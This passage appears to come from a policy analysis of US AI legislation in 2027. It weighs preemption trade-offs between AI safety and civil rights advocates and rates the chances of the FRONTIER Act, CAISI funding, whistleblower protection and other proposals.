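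The most serious objection is that one group could get its bill passed by trading away state laws the other wants to keep. Lori Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from AI policy researchers, safety groups and organisations that promote outside verification, but none from a union or long-established civil rights group. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and from a safety advocate's perspective he may be right. Civil rights groups would judge it differently if they lost state protections to a wider preemption clause in exchange for audits they had never asked for.

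Advocates can reduce that danger by agreeing on what they will oppose as well as what they want. Each camp could promise not to support any bill that overrides state laws the other supports, even if the bill contains everything it wants. The September 2026 joint letter to the Senate came close to this with a request that states remain free to go further than federal law. Such a promise would make it harder for safety groups to win binding rules, since many Republicans want preemption in return.

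### What could pass in 2027

Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump's veto will favour policies that his own officials have supported.

| Policy | Evidence of support | Main obstacle | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal basis and more money for CAISI | Unanimous House committee vote; Trump's own budget request | Who controls it | Good |
| Voluntary incident tracking and model documentation | House committee approval | Little time on the floor | Good |
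| Whistleblower protection | Sponsors from both parties | Company lobbying over its scope | Fair |
| Limits on children's chatbots | Sponsors from both parties; similar state laws | Age checks and free speech | Fair |
| Mandatory frontier audits and incident reports | FRONTIER and SAFE AI sponsors from both parties | Preemption; Trump's veto | Uncertain |
| Right to sue AI developers | A few Republicans, including Hawley | Business opposition; Trump's veto | Poor |
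| Mandatory audits for discrimination | Mostly Democrats | Trump's opposition to disparate-impact rules | Very poor |

Funding for CAISI has the clearest path through Congress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The House Science Committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032 and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill each year.

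A unanimous committee vote doesn't guarantee that the bill will become law, and its sponsors will have to start again if it hasn't passed by 3 January. Democrats may also refuse to give more money to an office that the White House controls unless the law requires the office to publish its findings. Trump could veto the bill over that condition, but he would be rejecting an expansion that his own budget requested.

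The two policies most likely to be adopted would require nothing of companies, and both would help safety advocates more than ethics advocates. Whistleblower protection is the binding rule most likely to help both groups. Sponsors of a wider package could make it fair by adding rules for children's chatbots and by requiring and funding CAISI, or another part of NIST, to test for discrimination. Trump's officials would probably resist the testing requirement, though it is much milder than requiring employers to pass an audit.
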